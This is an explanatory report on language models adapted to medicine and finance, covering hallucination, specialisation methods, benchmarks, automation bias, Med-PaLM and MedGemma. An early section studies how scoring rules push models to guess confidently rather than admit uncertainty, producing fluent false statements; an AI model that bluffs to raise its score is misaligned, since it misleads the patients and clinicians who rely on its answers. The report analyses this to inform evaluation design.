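# Specialised language models in medicine and finance: what they can do and how safe they are to rely on

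## How a language model is fitted to medicine or finance

A language model is a program trained on large amounts of text to predict the next piece of text, which lets it answer questions and hold conversations. GPT, Gemini and Claude are general models, built for any subject, and many doctors and investors use them as they are. Companies and universities have also adapted language models to medicine and finance. Some trained the model on medical or financial material, which produces a specialised model. Others built a product around a model by adding instructions, reference documents, tools and checks. Such a product is a specialised system, whether or not its makers also retrained the model.

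Developers adapt a model in the hope that it will make fewer mistakes on specialist questions. Their success depends partly on the method they use. The conclusions anyone can draw about the adapted model depend on how it was tested, since an exam score and a trial with patients support very different claims.

### Training, and why a fluent answer can be false

Training has two stages. In pretraining, the program processes a huge collection of text and adjusts its parameters, the numbers that determine its output, until the text it produces statistically resembles the collection. In post-training, developers refine the model with chosen examples and with scores for better and worse answers, so that it responds to a question instead of continuing it. Developers do not give the program a list of facts to consult at either stage, and it can produce a false sentence as fluently as a true one.

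A hallucination is a fluent statement by a model that is false or has no support in its sources. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, give a small example. They asked an open model for Kalai's birthday three times, with the instruction to reply only if it knew, and got three different wrong dates. Their explanation compares writing a valid statement with an easier job, sorting statements into valid and invalid ones. They prove that, roughly,

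error rate in writing ≥ 2 × error rate in sorting.

Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model with too little evidence about a person cannot tell the true date from the 364 false ones. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, we should expect a pretrained model to get at least a fifth of them wrong. The exact version of this estimate subtracts two correction terms, which are small when wrong answers far outnumber right ones and the model's probabilities are well calibrated. Medicine and finance have many facts like these birthdays, such as the dose for a rare disease or a footnote in one company's accounts.

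Post-training could teach a model to answer "I don't know" instead of guessing, but the usual scoring discourages this. Most tests award one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing always has the higher expected score. Of ten popular tests that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine gave no credit for abstaining. They propose announcing a confidence threshold *t* and deducting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for each error. At a threshold of 0.9, each error loses nine points, so guessing improves the expected score only when the chance of being right exceeds 90%.

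In a hospital, a hallucination might be a penicillin allergy listed in a discharge summary but absent from the patient's record. In finance, *InvestPhilBench* (Chen and Qu, 2026), a test of how well models reproduce the methods of famous investors, reports that several models confused 1986 with 1990 when attributing Warren Buffett's concept of "owner earnings". *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare* (McKinney, Vu and colleagues, 2026) describes a hallucination rate that counts statements the source text does not support, so even a true remark about a patient counts as a hallucination if it is not in the record.

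### Four ways of specialising

Training a model from scratch on specialist text changes the most, because the model learns every parameter from the chosen text. Bloomberg built BloombergGPT this way. *Exploring Large Language Models for Financial Applications* (2025) describes a common approach that mixes financial text with general text, presumably because filings alone would teach a model little ordinary English. Training from scratch requires a large cleaned archive, a research team and a great deal of computing. The resulting model becomes outdated because it contains nothing about drug approvals or mergers that happen after training stops. It is also still under pressure to guess, because the argument about birthdays applies to any collection of text with rare facts in it.

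Further training adjusts the parameters of an existing model. One form continues pretraining on specialist documents. Ponnock (2025), in *The Data Efficiency Frontier of Financial Foundation Models*, did this with two small Llama models, using 400 million tokens (words or fragments of words) from US company filings. Most of the improvement came within the first 200 million tokens, and the models' ability to predict general text stayed almost unchanged. The other form is fine-tuning, which uses a smaller, chosen set of examples, often questions paired with good answers. Google's Med-PaLM and the open-source FinGPT project both began with existing models. Further training needs much less computing than training a new model, but fine-tuning requires examples that a competent person has written or checked.

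Adapting a general model to medicine can improve it, but the gain depends heavily on the starting model. *Medmarks* (Warner, Grandhi and colleagues, 2026) compared 61 models on 30 medical benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. It ranked the models by win rate, roughly how often a model beats the others. Google's MedGemma models, which are medical versions of its open Gemma models, had higher win rates than the originals, at 0.378 against 0.321 for the small model and 0.502 against 0.461 for the larger one. A general model, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, had the highest win rate, at 0.663. In *Evaluating Multi-Turn Multimodal Diagnostic Reasoning on Challenging Real-World Clinical Cases* (2026), the small MedGemma outperformed its original in most specialties, while the larger one showed no advantage in nephrology, neurology or radiology.

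General models also improve quickly enough to overtake specialised ones. *Medical Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2026) reports that two medically trained models improved on their originals by about 17% and 20% in relative terms, but Qwen3-8B, a general model without medical tuning, had the best average in the comparison. *Are Large Language Models Reliable Reviewers?* (2026) tested models on finding errors in financial documents. Two finance-trained models scored well below the general Qwen3-8B, which itself scored only 40%. The paper concludes that the base model largely determines the best performance that fine-tuning can achieve.

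Further training can also harm a model. *Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models* (2026) found that UltraMedical, a Llama model fine-tuned for medicine, did worse on medical jargon than its general counterpart and was more overconfident about specialist words. The German medical models in *Can Continual Pre-training Bridge the Performance Gap* (2026) improved on medical tests but became wordier and sometimes mixed languages.

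Retrieval leaves the model's parameters unchanged. Software searches a collection for passages related to the question, adds them to the model's input and asks for an answer based on them. This requires a maintained and properly licensed library, a search index and longer inputs. The material can be as recent as the same day, and a reader can check the cited passage. Retrieval may also make medical training less useful. *MedMeta* (2026) compared MedGemma with plain Gemma at writing the conclusions of meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies. MedGemma did better when it had to rely on its training, but when both models received outside material, neither experts nor automated judges found a significant difference.

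Retrieval fails when the search returns the wrong page. Chen and Qu report that in FinanceBench, a test on company filings, giving the model the exact page with the evidence worked much better than any search set-up. Kalai and colleagues add that a model still has an incentive to guess when its search finds nothing, and that retrieving documents does not fix calculation errors.

The remaining method leaves a general model unchanged and adds instructions, tools and checks around it. The developer writes standing instructions, decides which parts of a patient's record or a client's portfolio the model receives, connects a calculator or a database, and may add a second pass that looks for errors. AI Consult, a tool that advises clinicians in Kenya, works this way. The developer pays for engineering and for each use, and has to repeat the testing whenever the supplier changes the model. A model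 that reasons poorly will still do so within such a system, and the checks catch only the kinds of error their designers anticipated.

Many products combine these methods, and researchers disagree on whether the combination beats a plain general model. Vishwanath, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) found that it did not, in *Generalist Large Language Models Outperform Clinical Tools on Medical Benchmarks*. The version later published in *Nature Medicine* compared two clinical products, OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI, with GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, according to TechTarget's *General-purpose AI beats out specialized clinical AI in some assessments*. In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026), by contrast, US doctors who did not know which system had produced an answer rated OpenEvidence above three general models. However, the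 questions in that study came from OpenEvidence's own users, while those in a contrary study it discusses came from an enterprise version of ChatGPT. Each kind of tool did best on questions that people had typed into that kind of tool. Spichak, reporting for the medical publisher JMIR, noted that neither side has much independent evidence on whether patients benefit.

### The ladder of evidence in medicine

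Exam questions are the most basic test. In a sample question on Google Research's *Med-PaLM* page, a 32-year-old woman who takes carbamazepine for seizures has a positive pregnancy test seven weeks after her last period, and the model must choose which of four complications most threatens the child. The answer is meningocele, a defect of the spine, because the drug raises the risk of such defects. Marking is quick and exact. Current models do very well on these questions. In *From Small to Large* (2026), the best model beat the 87% expert score on US licensing questions by 7.7 points, though it stayed below the experts on another exam set, MedMCQA. But exam questions supply every relevant fact and include the right answer among the options. Published questions can also leak into training text, in which case they test memory instead of reasoning.

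At the next level of testing, experts rate free-text answers, usually against criteria such as accuracy, omissions and possible harm. These answers are closer to what a patient or doctor would read. Expert rating is slow and the raters may disagree, so researchers often use another language model to grade the answers. McKinney and colleagues warn that such a grader can be biased towards models from its own family.

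Simulated cases also test whether the system can gather information by asking the right questions. An actor, or a second language model with a script, plays the patient. The weakness of this method is that simulated patients may not behave like real ones, who forget things and wander off the subject.

In supervised use, the system is used with real patients while a professional stays in charge. This can begin with silent deployment, in which the system runs on live cases but nobody acts on its output. Later, clinicians see the output and correct it. In one deployment that McKinney and colleagues describe, doctors reviewed machine-written discharge summaries and recorded the type of each error and how severe and likely any harm might be. Without a comparison group, however, nobody can tell whether patients did better than they would have without the system.

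A randomised trial provides a comparison group by randomly assigning people or clinicians to use the tool or go without it. Choosing which outcome to measure is difficult. Deaths matter far more than diagnostic accuracy, but they also depend on many other things, so a change in accuracy is easier to trace to the tool.

*LLM-assisted systematic review of large language models in clinical medicine* (Chen, Alyakin and colleagues, 2026) found 4,609 studies published between January 2022 and September 2025. According to a summary of the review, *Large Language Model Evidence Gaps in Clinical Medicine* (2026), 22.7% of the studies used real patient data, and only 19, about one in 240, were prospective randomised trials.

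A model that does well on a simple test may do worse in more realistic use. Raman, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2026), in *Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions*, analysed a trial in which models named the right condition in 95% of written cases, but members of the public who consulted them did so in only 34%. Replacing the doctors' wording with the patients' own lowered the models' figure to 83%, and letting the exchange run over several turns lowered it further to 64%. Raman and colleagues attribute the remaining 30 points to what people did with the answers, which no set of test questions can measure. The size of each drop depends on the order in which the changes are made, and another trial would give different numbers. Raman and colleagues also cite a study of health workers who liked a model's advice and reconsidered their test orders because of it,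 but became no better at testing the patients who needed it.

### The tests in finance

Tests of financial models can also be ranked, though there is less agreement about the order. The lowest tests use labelled text. People mark a headline or sentence as good or bad news, and the model is scored on its agreement with their labels. Chen and Qu report that FinMA, a model fine-tuned on 136,000 financial examples, beat the general-purpose GPT-4 on simple tasks of this sort but lost to it on open-ended reasoning.

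FinQA is a set of 8,281 questions about companies' financial reports. Each answer comes with its worked calculation, so a marker can check whether a model used the correct method or reached the right number by luck. Human experts answer about 91% correctly. A model that answers these questions accurately would be useful to an analyst, but its accuracy does not show that anyone would make money by using it.

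A backtest simulates how a strategy would have performed on past market data. It is inexpensive and can cover years of trading in an afternoon. However, information that was not available at the simulated date can inflate the results, a problem called look-ahead bias, and a language model's training text may well include later news. Live trading avoids this problem and uses real prices and fees, but the results take longer to arrive. Records of real investors show what customers did after receiving advice and what they earned, and are finance's closest equivalent to patient outcomes.

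### Two different places to be wrong

A biopsy, a scan or the course of the illness usually shows later whether a diagnosis was right, so a hospital can count the errors. This feedback is incomplete, because patients who recover at home never return to confirm the diagnosis, and for some conditions the best available standard is the agreement of a panel. Still, the signal is strong. If doctors are right in 80% of a certain kind of case and a tool is right in 90%, 64 cases are enough for the gap to equal two standard errors, a common threshold for taking a difference seriously.

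Price forecasts are harder to test because most of the movement in a price over a day is noise. A model that correctly predicts the direction of a share 52% of the time could be worth a good deal of money, but distinguishing its accuracy from chance by the same standard takes 2,500 independent forecasts, or about ten years of daily ones. Over a single year, a model with no skill may do very well by luck. Unlike the detection of a tumour, a price forecast also becomes less useful when many people act on it. If many investors buy on the same forecast, their buying raises the price at once and removes the profit.

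Much of finance involves tasks other than forecasting, and these vary in how easily the results can be checked. Anyone can check a revenue figure against the filing the same day. Portfolio advice is much harder to check, because the right amount of risk depends on the person and a bad outcome does not prove the advice wrong.

### When people follow the machine

Feedback matters partly because people use it to learn when to distrust an adviser. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's advice when the evidence or one's own judgement should have overruled it. For example, an analyst might keep a model's debt figure even though the filing open on the next screen gives a different one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment with 2,784 people in which participants corrected fewer of an AI system's mistakes when a correction took extra effort,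 or when they already had a favourable view of AI.

Medical training does not protect doctors against automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated suggestions. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial in Pakistan with 44 doctors who had just completed a 20-hour course on using AI critically. Each worked through six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's suggestions. For half the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in the suggestions for three of the cases. Those doctors scored 73% for diagnostic reasoning, against 85% for the others, a difference of 14 points after adjustment. About 70% of participants consulted the suggestions, according to NEJM Clinician. Experience offers only limited protection. In a study of mammogram reading that *Augmentation or erosion?* summarises, wrong suggestions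 cut the accuracy of even very experienced radiologists from 82% to 46%.

Both experiments made the adviser wrong far more often than a hospital would tolerate, so the effect may be harder to find in ordinary care. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a randomised trial with real patients, compared the notes of doctors who had the chatbot's help with the notes of those who did not. It found no sign that doctors had copied the chatbot's assessments. This is evidence against wholesale copying, but it does not show how the same doctors would respond to a plausible error.

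In finance, it is easier to measure how much AI advice influences people than whether they are wrong to follow it. *Do People Follow AI Advice?* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 400 South Korean employees divided a hypothetical pension balance among eleven products, saw one of two AI-generated portfolios, and could then revise their choices. About 37% of the difference between the cautious portfolio and the aggressive one carried over into the final choices. Neither portfolio was the correct answer, so following it was not a mistake in the way that following a false diagnosis is. But the two portfolios came from two versions of GPT given the same product information, and employees who happened to see the aggressive one took on more risk without a detectable improvement in return relative to that risk.

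## Med-PaLM: exam scores and doctors' ratings

Google introduced Med-PaLM, a medical language model, in December 2022 and followed it with Med-PaLM 2 in 2023. Researchers tried to measure how good the models' advice was by giving them exam questions, then asking doctors to rate their written answers to questions from the public. Google no longer offers either model, and current general models do much better on the same exam. But researchers still use the exam, and they still argue about whether medical training makes a language model better at medicine, a question the results raised.

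### Three models and seven datasets

Google built Med-PaLM in three stages. It first trained PaLM, a general model with 540 billion parameters, on 780 billion tokens of web pages, books, news, online conversations and computer code. It then fine-tuned PaLM on a large collection of general tasks phrased as instructions to produce Flan-PaLM. Finally, it gave Flan-PaLM a small amount of further training on answers written by clinicians to produce Med-PaLM. *Large Language Models Encode Clinical Knowledge* describes the work. Singhal, Azizi and colleagues released it as a preprint in 2022 and published a revised version in *Nature* in 2023.

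To test the models, the researchers assembled MultiMedQA, a benchmark made up of six existing datasets and a new one, HealthSearchQA. They created HealthSearchQA by typing the names of conditions and symptoms into a search engine and collecting the questions it suggested.

| Dataset | Source of the questions | Form of the answer | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | US medical licensing exam style | Multiple choice | 12,723 |
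| MedMCQA | Indian medical entrance exams | Multiple choice | about 194,000 |
| PubMedQA | Research abstracts | Yes, no or maybe | 1,000 |
| MMLU clinical topics | Exams in six subjects, such as anatomy | Multiple choice | 1,212 |
| LiveQA | Public enquiries to the US National Library of Medicine | Free text | 738 |
| MedicationQA | Public questions about medicines | Free text | 674 |
| HealthSearchQA | Common web searches | Free text | 3,173 |

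One MedQA question describes a 65-year-old man with increasingly stiff limbs, slow movements, a shuffling walk and a tremor that is worse at rest. An antiviral drug relieves his symptoms, and the options are amantadine, ribavirin, acyclovir, levodopa and zidovudine. The symptoms suggest Parkinson's disease, and the right answer is amantadine, an antiviral that also helps with Parkinson's. Levodopa is a standard treatment for the disease but is not an antiviral. Flan-PaLM chose amantadine and gave this reasoning. The HealthSearchQA questions are shorter and vaguer, such as "Is blood in phlegm serious?", and have no answer key.

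### The exam score

Flan-PaLM correctly answered 67.6% of the 1,273 test questions in the four-option version of MedQA. The previous best model, PubMedGPT, scored 50.3%, below the commonly quoted pass mark of about 60% for the US medical licensing exam.

Flan-PaLM, a general model with no special medical training, beat PubMedGPT, which had trained only on biomedical papers, by 17 points. Flan-PaLM had 200 times as many parameters, and most of the gain came from size. PaLM scored 25.7% with 8 billion parameters (about the same as guessing), 40.9% with 62 billion and 58.9% with 540 billion. Training on instructions raised the largest model's score to 60.3%. The rest of the gain came from self-consistency, a method in which the model works through each question 11 times, with some randomness, and the most common answer counts. On a harder version with five options per question, the score fell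 to 62.0%, just above the pass mark.

Med-PaLM itself scored 67.2% on the exam in a preliminary experiment in the preprint, where the researchers applied their medical tuning to exam questions. That is 0.4 points below Flan-PaLM's score, a difference of about five questions, which could easily be due to chance. The medical tuning therefore had no visible effect on the exam score.

Disagreement among a model's repeated answers is also a useful warning of error. The researchers had Flan-PaLM answer each question 41 times and set aside the 45% of questions on which its answers agreed least. Its accuracy on the rest rose to 82.5%. However, a tool that declines almost half of its questions would frustrate most doctors.

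### Instruction prompt tuning

Flan-PaLM could pass a multiple-choice exam, but it often answered patients' questions badly. Fine-tuning all 540 billion parameters would have been very expensive and would have needed many more examples than a few clinicians could write, so the researchers used a cheaper method that they called instruction prompt tuning.

First, five clinicians in the US and UK wrote example answers to questions from the three free-text datasets, dropping any question for which they could not write an ideal answer. That left 65 examples in the *Nature* version, up from 40 in the preprint.

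A language model first converts each token of its input into a vector, a list of numbers. In PaLM, each vector contains 18,432 numbers. The vectors in an ordinary prompt always correspond to real words. For the next step, the researchers placed 100 extra vectors in front of the prompt, which did not have to match any word. These vectors started with random values, which training then adjusted. The prompt itself contained the usual written instructions, sometimes a few worked examples, and then the question.

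Each training step used 32 examples. The model calculated the probability of the clinician's answer to each one. Software then worked out which way to change each number in the 100 extra vectors to make those answers more probable, and adjusted the numbers slightly. Flan-PaLM's original parameters stayed unchanged. The researchers ran 200 steps, so the model went over every example many times. Finally, a clinician compared answers from several trained versions and chose the best version.

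The number of trained parameters is easy to work out:

100 vectors × 18,432 numbers = 1,843,200 parameters.

That is about one trained number for every 293,000 of the 540 billion that stayed fixed. So few numbers and examples could hardly have taught the model much new medicine. More likely, they changed how it used what it already knew, leading it to give fuller and more careful answers. The unchanged exam score fits this explanation.

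### What the clinicians thought of the answers

To find out whether the answers had improved, Singhal and colleagues picked 140 questions at random, 100 from HealthSearchQA and 20 each from LiveQA and MedicationQA. None of them was among the training examples. A group of clinicians, Flan-PaLM and Med-PaLM all answered the questions. Nine other clinicians in the US, the UK and India then rated the answers without knowing who or what had written them. Only one clinician rated each answer. Five people in India with no medical background separately judged how helpful the answers were.

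| Share of answers that... | Flan-PaLM | Med-PaLM | Clinicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| agreed with scientific consensus | 61.9% | 92.6% | 92.9% |
| could lead to harm | 29.7% | 5.9% | 5.7% |
| contained wrong or inappropriate material | 16.1% | 18.7% | 1.4% |
| left out important information | 47.6% | 15.3% | 11.1% |
| were helpful, according to the lay raters | 60.6% | 80.3% | 91.1% |

Some accounts give the harm figures as 5.8% for Med-PaLM and 6.5% for clinicians. Those numbers come from the preprint's introduction, but its detailed results already showed 5.9% and 5.7%.

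The ratings are good evidence that the tuning improved on Flan-PaLM, since the share of potentially harmful answers fell by almost 24 points, more than five standard errors. They are much weaker evidence that Med-PaLM was as safe as a clinician. Its rate of 5.9% is about eight answers out of 140, and the difference between Med-PaLM and the clinicians has a standard error of nearly three points. The true gap could easily be five points in either direction, so Med-PaLM might have given harmful answers almost twice as often as the clinicians without the difference showing up in a study of this size.

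Rare dangerous answers are even harder to detect. If one answer in 200 were dangerous, a sample of 140 would have about a 50% chance of containing none. At that rate, a service that answered a million questions would give about 5,000 dangerous answers.

The sample was large enough to show a difference in how often answers contained wrong or inappropriate material. Med-PaLM's answers did so 13 times as often as the clinicians' and slightly more often than Flan-PaLM's. The researchers suggest that the tuning taught the model to write longer answers, which leave out less but have more room for mistakes. In the preprint, 10.7% of Med-PaLM's answers contained wrong or inappropriate material of great clinical significance, and none of the clinicians' did. So many of these errors seem unlikely to be harmless, so the harm ratings may have been too generous. Those ratings were also guesses about what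 might happen if someone followed the answers, since no patient did. Each answer had only one rater, so nobody could check whether a second clinician would have agreed.

### Med-PaLM 2

In *Towards Expert-Level Medical Question Answering with Large Language Models*, Singhal, Tu and colleagues (2023) replaced PaLM with a stronger general model, PaLM 2. Instead of adding trained vectors to the model's prompt, they fine-tuned the model itself on 193,000 exam questions and just 64 written answers to questions from the public. They weighted the written answers to make up a quarter of the training mixture.

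The third change was a new way of answering exam questions, called ensemble refinement. The model first writes 11 answers with its reasoning. It then receives all 11 along with the question and writes an improved answer. It does this second step 33 times, and the most common improved answer becomes the final one. Because generating 44 answers per question takes a lot of computation, the researchers used the method only for multiple-choice tests.

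Med-PaLM 2 scored 79.7% on MedQA with an ordinary prompt and 85.4% with ensemble refinement. The best-known figure, 86.5%, comes from a variant that the researchers fine-tuned only on MedQA questions and did not prepare for questions from the public. They also listed a score of 86.1% for GPT-4-base, an unreleased version of OpenAI's general model, with only five sample questions in its prompt. That is about five test questions short of the 86.5% result.

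When the researchers repeated the earlier test on 140 questions, with three raters for each answer, they found no clear difference between Med-PaLM 2's answers and physicians' answers. They then used a more sensitive design with 1,066 questions. Raters from a pool of 15 physicians saw two answers to the same question side by side, in random order and without being told where each came from, and chose the better one on nine criteria.

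The doctors who rated the answers preferred Med-PaLM 2's to the physicians' on eight of the nine criteria. For example, they judged that the model's answer better reflected medical consensus 72.9% of the time. They rated the physicians' answers better on the remaining criterion, which was containing less inaccurate or irrelevant material.

With more than a thousand questions, chance cannot explain a preference of that size, but the length of the answers might. On the 140-question set, the median answer was 794 characters long for Med-PaLM 2 and about 338 for physicians. A longer answer can include more relevant facts and also more irrelevant or false statements, which is what the raters reported. The researchers acknowledge that length may have helped the model. They also told the physicians only to write for a layperson of average reading ability, and did not describe a particular patient.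 In a clinic, a good doctor would often respond to a vague question by asking another, which this test did not allow. Google later worked on this problem with AMIE, a system that holds whole consultations.

The researchers also wrote 240 adversarial questions designed to draw out harmful or biased answers. Of these, 58 covered subjects such as drug use, suicide and medical misinformation, and 182 concerned health equity, including access to care and the effects of poor housing. Physicians rated 90.6% of Med-PaLM 2's answers as carrying a low risk of harm, up from 79.4% for the first Med-PaLM, but that still leaves almost one answer in ten that they did not consider low-risk. The results compare only the two models, so they don't show whether physicians would have done better on the same questions. Later benchmarks such as HealthBench and NOHARM examine harm in more detail.

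### What Google still offers

Google never released Med-PaLM's code or parameters, because it considered unmonitored medical use unsafe. In 2023 it began offering selected customers MedLM, a family of commercial models developed from Med-PaLM 2. LLM Reference's *MedLM Models by Google DeepMind* lists a medium and a large version, which ran on Google's cloud platform. According to a reply in the Google Cloud forum thread *Using MedLM with google-genai lib*, access to MedLM would end on 29 September 2025.

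MedGemma has replaced it. This is a family of open models that anyone can download and adapt under Google's terms. The first release, in May 2025, included a 4-billion-parameter model that handles text and images and a 27-billion-parameter model that handles only text (Google, 2026). A 27-billion-parameter version that also handles images followed in July 2025. In January 2026, MedGemma 1.5 added support for CT and MRI scans and for comparing a patient's chest X-rays over time.

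The newest version, MedGemma 2, came out on 3 December 2026. *Introducing MedGemma 2* (Mohta and Golden, 2026) presents it as a model for developers who build clinical tools for servers or offline devices. *Google Launches MedGemma 2, Its Most Advanced Open Health AI Model Yet* (Faisal, 2026) describes two sizes. The larger has 25.2 billion parameters but uses only 3.8 billion for each token, which reduces the computing it needs. The smaller runs on phones, tablets and laptops. Both can consult patient records and call other software, for example to calculate a clinical score.

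According to Redacción Médica's *MedGemma 2* (2026), the small version of the model scores 82.3% on MedQA, up from 69.1% for its predecessor. A medical model that fits on a phone now scores well above the 540-billion-parameter Med-PaLM of four years earlier. The 13-point rise over the previous MedGemma does not show how much medical training helps, because Google also changed the underlying general model from Gemma 3 to Gemma 4.

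MedGemma is a component for developers, not a finished assistant for doctors. In *Next generation medical image interpretation with MedGemma 1.5*, Golden and Mahvar (2026) describe Google's open health models as starting points that developers should evaluate and adapt. The licence requires anyone who wants to use the model directly for diagnosis or treatment to have it approved as a medical device first, according to The Decoder's *Google's MedGemma 1.5 brings 3D CT and MRI analysis*.

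### Did the medical training help?

Medical tuning greatly improved Med-PaLM's written answers but did not raise its exam score. For Med-PaLM 2, Google changed the general model, the training and the prompting together, so it is impossible to tell how much the medical training contributed to the rise in the exam score to 86.5%.

Microsoft researchers challenged the need for such training in November 2023. They left GPT-4's parameters unchanged and designed a better way to ask it exam questions, called Medprompt. For each test question, software searched the MedQA training set for similar questions and placed them in the prompt, along with the reasoning GPT-4 had written when it answered them correctly. GPT-4 then answered the new question several times, with the options in a different order each time, and its most common answer became the final one. Shuffling the options reduces the effect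 of any bias towards a position, such as option A. GPT-4 scored above 90% on MedQA with this method, as *Multimodal Artificial Intelligence in Medicine* notes, and so overtook Med-PaLM 2.

Medprompt showed that a general model could beat the best medical model of the time without medical fine-tuning. The comparison was between two different models, GPT-4 and PaLM 2, so it doesn't rule out a benefit from medical training. GPT-4 might have done better still with it. Medprompt also relied on thousands of medical questions with known answers, which it used as examples in prompts instead of as training data.

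A fairer test compares a medical model with the general model it was built from. Jeong and colleagues (2024), in *Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models*, did this for seven medical language models and two that also handle images. The developers had continued the pretraining of general models on public biomedical text, and had usually claimed that this improved their scores. Jeong and colleagues gave each model three worked examples before each question. The medical language models did better than their originals in 12.1% of comparisons, tied statistically in 49.8% and did worse in 38.2%.

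An extended version of the study, *The Limited Impact of Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models*, covers ten medical language models and adds questions about clinical notes. On these questions, the medical models won only 26.7% of the comparisons, tied 16.7% and lost 56.7%, even though medical training should have helped with the abbreviations and jargon that fill such notes. Jeong and colleagues suggest that general models may have already learned most of the medicine in the public texts. Training on those texts again would then add little and might damage other skills, such as following instructions.

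These results are also dated, since every model in them is at least two years old. They apply most directly to continued pretraining on public papers. Med-PaLM was instead tuned on new answers that clinicians wrote for the purpose. The advantage this gave it has probably shrunk too, because developers now train general models extensively to give the public careful answers, whereas Flan-PaLM in 2022 had little training in answering patients' questions.

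More recent comparisons show a greater benefit from medical training. Sellergren, Kazemzadeh and colleagues (2026), in *An open vision-language model for diverse medical applications*, compared the first MedGemma models with the plain Gemma 3 models on tasks that were not used in their training. MedGemma did 2.6 to 10% better at answering questions about medical images, 15.5 to 18.1% better at classifying findings on chest X-rays, and 10.8% better at tasks that required it to act in several steps. The researchers work for Google, which makes both sets of models, but Warner and colleagues also ranked MedGemma above Gemma.

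The largest gain was on X-rays, plausibly because the public web contains a great deal of medical text but far fewer scans with an expert's findings attached. A general model may therefore have more to learn from medical images than from more papers. But image training does not guarantee an improvement, since neither of the image models that Jeong and colleagues tested in 2024 consistently outperformed the model it was built from.

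All of these studies used benchmarks. *Small Language Models for Emergency Departments Decision Support* (2025) points out that there is still no conclusive evidence that medical models consistently do better than general ones in everyday clinical practice.

### Running a model inside the hospital

Supporters of models like MedGemma reply that a hospital may not be able to use the best general model, because the strongest ones run on their suppliers' computers and the hospital would have to send patient data there. Golden and Pilgrim (2025), in *MedGemma*, give privacy and efficiency as reasons for releasing small open models. A hospital can run such a model on its own server, so no record leaves the building. A clinic with a poor internet connection can run the smallest version on a laptop. The hospital can also train the model further on its own material, for example for one specialty.

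Downloading a model also gives a hospital control over it. The hospital can keep using the version it tested, whereas a supplier may change or withdraw a model that runs in the cloud. MedLM's customers had to find a replacement less than two years after its launch. But the hospital, rather than a supplier, must then buy, maintain and secure the computers, check the model's answers and decide when to update it.

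Some evidence suggests that a small open model can be used with little loss of quality. In *Benchmarking large language models and clinicians using locally generated primary healthcare vignettes*, Mwaniki, Musau and colleagues (2026) tested MedGemma and four general models on 507 cases written by Kenyan nurses. Six family physicians scored the answers on 11 criteria without knowing their source. The five models' average scores for agreement with medical guidelines ranged from 4.25 to 4.72 out of 5. OpenAI's o3 scored highest on most criteria, but the models' results largely overlapped.

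The Kenyan doctors who answered the same cases averaged 2.86 on guidelines. This comparison needs caution because more than half of them had under a year's experience, and they wrote their answers by hand in about 10 to 15 minutes each. The models also date from mid-2025, and the best general models have improved since.

Privacy is a good reason to use an open model, but not a reason to choose one with medical training, because general models such as Gemma and Qwen can also run on a hospital's own server. A hospital that wants to keep its data on site still has to choose between MedGemma 2 and the general Gemma 4, and the safest way to choose is to test both on its own cases.

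## Clinical benchmarks: knowledge, reasoning and harm

The licensing-exam questions in MedQA, which Google used to test Med-PaLM, no longer separate the best models. Leading models now answer about 95% of the 1,273 test questions correctly, so a one-point lead is about 13 questions, little more than chance would produce. Researchers have therefore used conversations, referral letters and hospital records to build tests in which a model has to write advice or decide what to ask next.

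Exams also mostly test recall, which models do best. In the prenatal diagnosis exam reported in *Discrepancy between medical knowledge and clinical reasoning*, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 made no mistakes on the matching questions. But even the best model scored up to 25 percentage points below the chief physician on questions that described a patient.

Exam questions also supply the relevant facts, which doctors normally have to gather themselves. "No patient ever came to see me with a nice summary," said Dominic King of Microsoft AI in The Express Tribune's *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* (2026). *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* describes a study in which Hager and colleagues gave models 2,400 real patient cases in a simulated clinic. The models strayed from guidelines and misread laboratory results, and their answers depended on the order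 of the information.

### HealthBench

OpenAI released HealthBench in May 2025. It consists of 5,000 realistic health conversations in 49 languages, which OpenAI developed with 262 doctors from 60 countries, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*. Each conversation ends with a message from a patient or health worker, and the model writes the next reply.

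Doctors wrote a separate list of marking criteria, called a rubric, for each conversation, with about 48,000 criteria in all. A criterion carries positive points if it describes something a good reply should contain, and negative points if it describes something a reply should avoid. Another language model, GPT-4.1, decides which criteria the reply meets. The score is

points earned ÷ the highest total a reply could earn.

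A rubric that adds and deducts points can give a dangerous reply a higher mark than a safer one, because thoroughness can make up for a harmful error. Suppose a parent writes that a two-year-old has just swallowed some unknown tablets and seems fine. An invented rubric might give 10 points for telling the parent to call a poison centre at once, 7 for asking what the tablets were and 3 for listing warning signs, for a maximum of 20. It might deduct 8 for advice to make the child vomit, which can cause further injury. A reply that only tells the parent to call the poison centre scores 10/20, or 50%. A reply that does all three but also recommends vomiting scores (10 + 7 + 3 − 8)/20, or 60%.

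OpenAI published these scores for some of its models from 2024 and 2025:

| Model | All conversations | Hard set | Consensus criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 32.0% | 0.0% | 88.7% |
| o1 | 41.8% | 7.9% | 91.5% |
| o4-mini | 50.1% | 17.5% | 91.8% |
| o3 | 59.8% | 31.6% | 92.8% |

The hard set contains 1,000 conversations on which models did badly. GPT-4o scored zero on it because its deductions cancelled out its points and averages cannot fall below zero, so its replies could still have contained something useful. The consensus column counts only criteria that at least two doctors had validated, and the four models score almost the same on those. Most of the gap between GPT-4o and o3 must therefore come from criteria that fewer doctors had checked.

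Average scores also hide unreliable replies, which matters because a patient usually gets only one reply and it may be a bad one. *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025) notes that scores fell by about a third when researchers looked at a model's worst replies instead of its average ones. Models were least reliable at recognising emergencies and asking for missing information.

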